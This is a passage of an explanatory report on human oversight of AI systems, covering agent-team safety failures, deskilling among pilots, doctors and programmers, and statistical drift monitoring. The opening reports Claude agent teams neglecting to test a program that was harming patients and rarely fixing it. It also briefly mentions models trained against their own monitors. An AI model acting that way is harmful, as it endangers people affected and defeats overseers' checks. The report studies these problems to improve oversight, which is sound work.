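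Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 points for the other two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was harming patients, and, when they did discover this, less likely to try to fix it. Each agent kept to its assigned part, and none took charge of the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help.

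The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. They also estimated how much of each gain remained after they adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Gain left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
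| One agent in charge of safety | 26 points | 6 points |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Specification and agent in charge | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, as expected if neglected checking caused the gap. This doesn't prove the cause, because the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it instead made the agents' decisions more cautious.

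Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. The best results came from combining the specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

The evidence is weaker on the study's other programming task, a system that recommends news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Still, an operator who replaces a human approver with a group of AI reviewers can't assume that one of them will check the combined result, and should test whether any does.

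## Why human overseers lose skill

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it or helping with it. For example, an analyst who approves refunds at a bank that uses an automated agent might study every case and still approve a wrong one, because she no longer remembers how to settle a dispute herself. Deskilling differs from complacency, in which she could find the error but doesn't look. It also differs from never having learned the skill, which may be true of a colleague who joined after the bank introduced the agent.

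The bank could distinguish inattention from lost skill by having the analyst and her colleague settle old disputes without the agent, in a test they know about. If the analyst does as well as she did before the agent arrived, her mistakes at work probably come from inattention. If she does worse, she has lost skill. A low score for her colleague would show only that he can't do the task. The comparison requires a score from before the agent arrived, which few employers are likely to have.

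### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. It has four main premises:

1. Automation does the routine work, so operators stop practising it.
2. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them.
3. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.
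4. They have to do so at short notice, before they know what state the plant is in.

If all four are true, operators are least prepared when they are most needed. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator facing a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She also reports a concern that early automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

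### What airline pilots forget

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on the first two premises. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills. Only two also turned off the flight director, which tells a pilot what control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. Automation had therefore removed some practice in flying by hand and all practice in older methods of navigation.

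The researchers then switched off the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Hold the speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Set the final course for landing | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning a landing | 7 of 16 |
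| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold the altitude when one altimeter is wrong | 12 of 16 |

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, remembering what came next and diagnosing faults. Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without an error. When the researchers falsified all the airspeed readings, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off.

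The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't measure how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation mistakes, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill through disuse, but inattention may also have caused some of the errors directly.

In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills declined significantly.

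*Flying the Needles* (2016) found more loss of hand-eye skill. In that study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, followed the correct path less closely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while this study averaged all deviations. Hand flying may become less precise long before it becomes dangerous. Bainbridge similarly thought that disuse most harmed fine control of the size and timing of movements.

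People who oversee software depend mainly on the skills that fade faster. The bank's analyst has to remember procedures, keep track of a case and recognise when something doesn't fit.

### When people have to take over

Whether Bainbridge's last two premises hold depends more on the system. Designers leave people whatever they can't automate, which she calls an arbitrary collection of tasks, so the remaining work isn't always the hardest. The bank may have people handle large refunds because mistakes would be expensive, even if the cases are simple. But an operator who takes over because the automation failed usually faces an unusual situation.

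The amount of warning people get before they have to take over also varies. If the bank's agent fails, the disputes can wait while the analyst looks up the rules, but an aircraft has to keep flying. In 2009, the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew soon after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the crash as a case of skill degradation. However, the accident report passage it quotes lists the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause, which is closer to never having learned a skill than to losing it.

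Bainbridge's conclusion is therefore strongest for systems that can't simply stop, and for skills that people rarely use and can't quickly look up.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

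Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after. In the second period, whether the doctor used AI depended on the date of the examination. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* also reports the results of the AI-assisted examinations.

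| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

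The fall is probably too large to be chance, but the comparison can't establish that AI caused it. Anything else that changed that winter could have had the same effect, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals that continued without AI. The patients also differed between the two periods. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because adenomas were more common in men. The odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the introduction compared with before was 0.73 unadjusted, and 0.69 after adjusting for the recorded differences between patients. Those differences don't explain the decline, but unrecorded ones might. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find, or make clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the later period had been assigned at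 random.

The Polish doctors' detection rate of 25.3% with AI is also puzzling. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, about a fifth. The same relative improvement would have raised the Polish doctors' rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Either the tool helped less than in those trials, or something reduced detection both with and without it, such as a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the tool only partly offset.

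Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, also suggested in The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the doctors in the unaided group had already become worse through using it. In Poland, AI-assisted work looks 2.9 points better than unaided work in the same months but 3.1 points worse than unaided work before doctors had the tool.

If AI did cause the decline, a change of habit is a more plausible explanation than disuse, which is unlikely because the doctors were very experienced and still did 47% of the examinations in the second period without AI. Zhou mentions a study in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI detection. If doctors had begun to wait for the tool's markings and kept doing so when it was off, they might still have been able to search properly when they tried, so the problem would be closer to inattention than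 to lost ability.

### Replies and newer studies

In a commentary published with the Polish study, Omer Ahmad called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", as The ASCO Post reports. The physician Shazia Siddique said in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* that the best performers had declined the most, but the study can't support that claim because, as Zhou notes, it included too few examinations to analyse the doctors individually. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and treats the result as an early signal.

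A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
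|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI. The comparison adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

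Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest polyps, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination had not fallen either, so the loss may mostly affect small growths.

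A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, suggests that the tool may distract them with trivial growths. That would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill, and a doctor could avoid it by turning the tool off.

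### Programmers who learn with AI help

Randomised trials give firmer evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

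The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap the study reports as 17% (*p* = 0.01). The group did not finish significantly faster. The largest difference was on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
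|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. The trial also measured learning immediately after about half an hour of work with a model that is now old. Its main result is still causal, because the trial assigned the assistant at random.

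People can also fail to understand work they have just produced. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend their game without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting code.

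Students with weak and strong backgrounds produced equally accurate games when they used the agent, but the stronger students understood the code better. An employer who looks only at finished work could therefore miss that some of the people responsible for it can't check it. A programmer quoted in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had built a project with unfamiliar tools and could verify what it did, but not the code itself. In the paper's survey, 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, although that figure reflects their opinions rather than a test of skill.

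AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials with conflicting results. In one, about 1,000 school students did 48% better on maths practice with a GPT-4 tutor but 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers produced no detectable loss. In another trial, of 211 people, access to AI raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but that no trial has yet randomly assigned this. Most of these trials tested learners, so they provide little evidence about whether experienced workers lose skills they already have.

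### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Airlines can similarly let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights, and *Flying the Needles* suggests moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul routes. However, a small survey of airlines, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), found that some discourage or prohibit manual flying with passengers. Some pilots also fear that the software monitoring their flights will flag a deviation. EASA, the European aviation regulator, makes recommendations on manual flying in its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but doesn't require airlines to follow them.

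Unaided work also leads to more mistakes when the machine is better. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI, so they would miss polyps in about 8 more of every 100 patients they examined without it. AI brought the experienced doctors no measurable benefit, so practising without it would make little difference. The bank can avoid most of the extra mistakes if its analyst settles some disputes before she sees the agent's answer, which also guards against automation bias.

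It remains uncertain how much unaided work people need to maintain their skill. If AI did cause the decline in Poland, doing nearly half of all examinations without AI did not prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better than constant alternation, which would fit the Norwegian result, but neither study tested this.

Simulators let people practise without risk. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, describes a trial in which 15 novices either trained on a surgical simulator or received no training. Five months later, the trained group scored slightly lower on the simulator but had kept their skill at a real operation on a pig. The trial was small and tested how well new skills last, so it doesn't show how often experienced surgeons need to refresh theirs.

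Simulators are less useful for failures that nobody has foreseen. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots whose regular training had included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies to prepare operators for unforeseen failures. She also noted that a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require an expensive, realistic one.

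Regular tests could identify people who need more practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and that hospitals assess it periodically. Ordinary work provides too little data for such assessments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A test using recorded examinations with known answers would need fewer cases, because every case could contain something to find. Tests of how well people take over from automation should also include unexpected failures, as when Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the cockpit's warnings.

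Developers can also change how the AI helps. The maths tutor did less harm when it gave hints. In another trial that Fan reviews, people who practised empathic communication improved by 0.98 standard deviations when AI assessed and guided their attempts. But people may not choose the help that teaches them most. The students in the study by Balepur and colleagues preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less.

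### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some skills no longer justify the cost of practice. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because AI can easily correct errors of syntax. Few people would ask accountants to practise long division in case their software failed. If a system fails *f* times a year, skilled staff reduce the loss from each failure by *S*, and practice costs *K* a year, then practice is worthwhile for this purpose only if

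*fS* > *K*

Suppose the bank's agent fails once every two years, and keeping analysts in practice at settling disputes costs €30,000 a year. If disputes can wait until the supplier repairs the agent, skilled analysts might save €10,000 per failure, or €5,000 a year, so the bank should let them lose the skill. If the agent instead starts approving wrong refunds, and only someone who can settle a dispute would notice, skilled analysts might save €200,000 per failure, or €100,000 a year, which is more than the practice costs.

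The objection therefore fails when people need the skill to recognise errors as well as to do the work, as in debugging, where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. It also fails when a bank uses its analysts' judgements as labels to retrain or check a model, because their mistakes would become part of the ground truth. A skill that seems obsolete may also be a step towards one that people still need. Trainees who never settle simple disputes, for example, may not learn to judge difficult ones.

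The objection is stronger when people could not check the system even with full skill. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a human monitor has an impossible task. An automated reviewer may then be better, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, where it caught far more than people did. But if the reviewer has the same weaknesses as the system it checks, both may fail on the same cases, and the operator will still need someone who can do the work.

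## Monitoring a system in use

Overseers who check less or have lost the skill to check will miss some of a system's errors. Operators can also monitor the system by collecting statistics while it runs. A bank that screens payments can monitor four things, each with its own weakness.

| What the bank monitors | When the data arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts and devices | Immediately | Many changes do no harm |
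| Outputs, such as scores and blocked payments | Immediately | The same total can hide different errors |
| Errors | After the true outcome is known | The data are late and incomplete |
| Overseers, such as how often analysts overrule the screen | Within days | Fewer corrections can mean fewer errors or less attention |

A bank most needs to know about its system's errors, but this is the last information it gets. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay before the true outcome is known at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Suspicions of money laundering can take years to resolve. Until then, the bank has only indirect evidence of how well the system works.

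### Comparing new data with old

Banks often monitor inputs and scores with the population stability index, or PSI. A developer divides the range of a feature into bins and records the share of old cases in each bin, *p*ᵢ, and the share of new cases, *q*ᵢ. The index adds up one term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the index is zero only if the shares are identical. A value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift, by a common rule of thumb.

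In the earlier example of covariate shift, online purchases rose from 20% to 40% of payments before Christmas. The calculation below uses one bin for online payments and one for all others.

| | Old share | New share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.196 |

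The result is just under 0.2, so the bank would get no alarm, although the screen's precision had fallen from 29% to 21%.

The index is even less useful for rare outputs. When the new deceptions appeared in the example of concept drift, the share of payments that the screen blocked fell from 1.395% to 1.255%. With one bin for blocked payments and one for the rest, the PSI is only 0.00015, because each term depends on the absolute change in a share. Counting blocked payments each day works better. The count would normally vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 37, so a drop of 140 stands out, although the count alone would not show the cause.

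The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, compares two samples of a numerical feature without bins. For every possible value, it takes the share of old cases at or below that value and the corresponding share of new cases. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares. With *n* old and *m* new cases, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when

*D* > 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

Suppose 60% of last month's payments and 61% of today's were for €50 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other amount. *D* is then 0.01. With 1,000 payments in each sample, the threshold is 0.061 and the test does not detect the shift. If each sample has 100,000 payments, the threshold falls to 0.006 and the test detects it, although the shift is the same size and probably harmless. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in use in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the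 shifts mattered in practice.

### Detecting a rise in errors

Once labels arrive, the bank can monitor errors directly. João Gama and colleagues published a simple way to do this in 2004, the drift detection method, or DDM. It works through the labelled cases in order:

1. After case number *i*, calculate the error rate so far, *e*, and its standard error, *s* = √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*i*).
2. Keep the values of *e* and *s* from the point at which their sum was lowest, and call them *e*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ.
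3. Give a warning when *e* + *s* reaches *e*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ, and start saving the cases that follow.
4. Declare drift when *e* + *s* reaches *e*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ, retrain the model on the saved cases, and start counting again.

The bank could apply this to confirmed frauds and count each one the screen missed as an error. Suppose the screen has missed 200 of the first 1,000. Then *e*ₘᵢₙ is 0.2, *s*ₘᵢₙ is about 0.0126, and the drift threshold is 0.238. If the new deceptions then raise the share of missed frauds to 48%, the method gives a warning after about 50 more frauds and declares drift after about 100.

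At 500 frauds a day, 100 frauds occur in about five hours. But if the bank takes 30 days to confirm them, the screen will have missed about 4,200 more frauds than usual before the alarm. Some victims never report the fraud. If the bank learns of only half the deceptions the screen missed, it will calculate a recall of 63% when the true figure is 52%.

A long good record makes DDM slower to detect drift, because *e* is an average over all cases since the last reset. After 10,000 frauds instead of 1,000, DDM would need about 300 new ones to declare drift. ADWIN, another common detector, avoids this by keeping a window of recent results. It drops the older part of the window when that part's average differs from the newer part's by more than chance would explain.

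### How false alarms accumulate

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a bank tests 14 independent features every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

In a 30-day month, the bank can expect false alarms on about 15 days. Real features are often related, so the alarms cluster on fewer days.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 14 features is then tested at a threshold of about 0.36%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls back to about 5%. The stricter threshold also makes small, real shifts harder to detect.

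A low base rate makes the problem worse, as it did for the payment screen. Suppose harmful drift occurs on one day in 100, and uncorrected tests raise an alarm on 90% of those days. Fewer than 2% of the days with an alarm will then have harmful drift. If the correction lowers the detection rate to 70%, it still raises that share to about 13%. Engineers who investigate the alarms and keep finding nothing have good reason to stop, like the analyst whose refund agent is nearly always right.

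Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared five detectors over 30 simulated days, using a single standard dataset of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. To count false alarms, Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same records, so there was no real drift to detect. To test detection, Singh gradually raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

The comparison included PSI, the KS test, and two tests of all features together, MMD and LSDD. The fifth method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often. The table gives averages over five runs, and the detection rates are for batches of 200.

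| Detector | False alarm days of 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days of 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

PSI gives false alarms in small batches because its average rises as the batch shrinks, even when nothing has changed. With *B* bins, a batch of *n* cases and a much larger reference sample, that average is roughly (*B* − 1)/*n*. For the ten bins that Singh used, it is 0.18 for a batch of 50, almost at the threshold of 0.2, and only 0.045 for a batch of 200. This is a problem for a hospital that monitors a few dozen patients a day, but not for a bank with 100,000 payments a day.

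The low false-alarm counts for the other detectors are harder to accept. KS tests on 14 independent features should have given false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days, but Singh reports fewer than one. The test gives fewer false alarms on features with few distinct values, which may explain part of the gap. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that PSI needs large batches, but weak evidence that the KS test rarely gives false alarms. It also changed only one feature, so it doesn't establish that MMD would miss a shift in several features at once.

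### Why inputs alone cannot reveal some concept drift

If concept drift leaves the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), unchanged, no detector that receives only inputs can notice it. The proof takes four steps:

1. Such a detector turns a batch of inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ into one of two results, alarm or no alarm. It can use stored training data as well, but it receives no new outcomes.
2. If the cases are independent, the probability of a particular batch is *p*(*x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ). The outcomes *y* do not appear in it.
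3. The drift changes *p*(*y* | *x*) and leaves *p*(*x*) as it was, so every batch is exactly as probable as before.
4. The probability of an alarm is the total probability of all the batches that trigger one, so it is also the same as before.

A detector that gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary days will therefore also raise an alarm on 5% of days with this kind of drift. Larger batches and better tests don't change this. Monitoring the model's scores has the same limitation, because a fixed model calculates them from the inputs.

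Real drift often leaves some trace in the inputs. For example, customers who send money to a criminal may be paying that recipient for the first time. But criminals gain by making these payments look ordinary, so the bank can't count on such traces.

Another study by Solozobov, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), uses 590,540 online card transactions to illustrate the problem. Solozobov divided them into six 30-day windows, used the first as the reference, and monitored the features, the scores and the model's uncertainty in the other five. In one scenario, Solozobov left the features unchanged and relabelled a growing share of frauds as honest, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The monitors detected the change in none of the five windows. When Solozobov added noise to three features, the monitors detected it in all five, whether or not the labels had also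 changed.

The result of zero was certain in advance, because the monitors received the same inputs with or without the relabelling. It illustrates the proof but does not measure how often real concept drift goes undetected. The relabelling also made fraud rarer, so it was not pure concept drift. The perfect result on altered features is probably too optimistic for practice, because Solozobov counted a change as detected when the monitors' combined score differed from its value on an unaltered copy of the same month, and no operator has such a copy. Solozobov's other study repeated the exercise on 1.37 million loans and again found that the monitors did not respond when only the labels changed.

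### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods detect a shift and also estimate whether it has made the model worse. Because the labels are missing, they need an assumption to make that estimate.

Confidence-based performance estimation assumes that the model's scores are still reliable probabilities, so about 30 of every 100 payments with a score of 0.3 should be frauds. The bank can then estimate precision and recall on the same day by adding up the scores of blocked payments and of all payments. In the Christmas example, the scores stayed accurate, so this method would have detected the fall in precision that PSI narrowly missed. In the example of concept drift, it would still estimate recall at near 80% when recall had fallen to 52%, because the model gives the deceptions scores similar to those of honest payments.

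A bank can also extrapolate from the labels that arrive first. If victims normally report 40% of frauds within a week, 120 reports in the first week suggest about 300 frauds in total. This assumes that victims report as quickly as before. Someone who has sent money to a supposed investment adviser may take months to realise that it is gone, so a shift to this kind of scam can make fraud appear to fall.

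Another approach is to look for cases on which similar models disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a model whose last layer represents a range of plausible settings, from which they can draw many variants. For each batch of held-out data, they record the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. Once the model is in use, they do the same for a batch of new, unlabelled cases and raise an alarm if the rate is higher than in, say, 90% of the held-out batches. High disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the right answer for the new cases, much as equally accurate image classifiers differed on pixelated photographs.

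Nguyen and colleagues applied a model to tissue images from a different hospital, where it was known to do worse. The method detected the problem 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. On heart disease records from other hospitals, it detected the problem only 38% of the time with 10 patients and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs. Detectron, an older method, reached 82% on those records with 50 patients, but it needs the original training data and further training during use.

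Nguyen and colleagues also monitored a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients. They trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods, in which its performance hardly declined. Their method raised few alarms, while some tests for any shift raised more. Fewer false alarms help a hospital whose mix of patients changes constantly without making the model worse.

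The mathematical guarantee assumes that the true relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same in training and in use, so it does not cover concept drift. The method can therefore help separate harmful covariate shift from harmless shift. It gives no assurance against a new deception that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Labelling a small random sample

The most direct way to avoid these assumptions is to find out the true outcome for some cases. Checking a random sample of all cases, not just the blocked payments that investigators already check, gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate under any kind of drift, as long as the labels are right.

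The sample can be small if errors are fairly common. Suppose the bank's refund agent normally proposes a wrong refund in 2% of disputes, and an experienced analyst settles 200 random disputes from scratch each month. The bank can expect about four wrong refunds in the sample. If it investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true error rate rises to 6%, the bank will detect the change in the first month about 85% of the time.

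Rare errors take far more work to monitor. The payment screen normally misses 100 frauds among the 98,605 payments it lets through. In a random sample of 5,000 of those payments, the bank would expect to find about 5 missed frauds normally and about 12 after the deceptions appear. If it set an alarm at 10 or more, the alarm would go off about 3% of the time without the deceptions and about 77% of the time with them. Checking the sample would take one person 52 working days at five minutes a payment.

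The bank could reduce the review work by sampling more heavily from payments it considers risky and weighting the results to correct for this. That helps only if those payments include the new frauds. The labels can also be wrong. A customer who still believes the criminal's story will tell the bank she meant to make the payment, so the reviewer also has to ask whom she paid and why.

Solozobov recommends checking against true labels at intervals shorter than the longest time an operator could tolerate undetected drift. For example, monthly sampling is too infrequent if 140 extra missed frauds a day would cost the bank more in a week than a sample does.

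### Monitoring the overseers

A random sample also makes statistics about overseers easier to interpret. Suppose analysts reject 1% of the refunds the agent proposes, and the independent sample shows that 2% of the proposals are wrong. The analysts are then catching at most half of the errors. If a later sample puts the error rate at 6% and the analysts still reject 1%, they are catching at most a sixth, a change that the rejection rate alone would not show.

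Solozobov includes rejections, customer complaints and the volume of manual reviews among the signals an operator can monitor while waiting for labels. These signals can reflect concept drift that input monitoring misses, because a person may notice that a payment makes no sense. But they appear days or weeks after the problem starts, depend on people who are still attentive, and can also change because of a new policy or a staff shortage.

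### Monitoring in practice

The American standards institute NIST asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 that included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

Many of the technical complaints match the problems above. Participants lacked reliable ground truth, agreed baselines, and thresholds for acting on a change. Some did not know what their organisation would do if a monitor detected an anomaly. Records were often spread across several computer systems, and a firm that bought a model from a supplier might know little about how it worked. Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, since the most useful records may contain customers' personal data.

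Participants also described incentives against monitoring. Customers may not want to pay for it, competitors are racing to release products, and firms have little reason to report incidents. Internal approval for a field study can take months. Rao and colleagues also cite research on legal exposure as a reason for keeping information private. A firm that measures its system's errors creates a record that a court or regulator may later use against it, while one that doesn't can say it knew of no problem. Firms, like individual overseers, have even less incentive to check when others bear most of the loss.

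Firms that do monitor may choose the wrong measures. Participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get, which would lead a bank to track input statistics rather than missed frauds. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. If managers reward a team for having few alarms, the team can raise the thresholds. The same can happen when developers train a model against its own monitor, as in Google's run with the misapplied penalty.

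Questions about people took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers. Participants wanted to know how users change their behaviour as they get used to a system, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area. The report collects opinions, so it is evidence that these obstacles exist but not of how common they are. It doesn't measure how many firms monitor their systems or how well they do it.

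### Legal duties in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must also monitor it.

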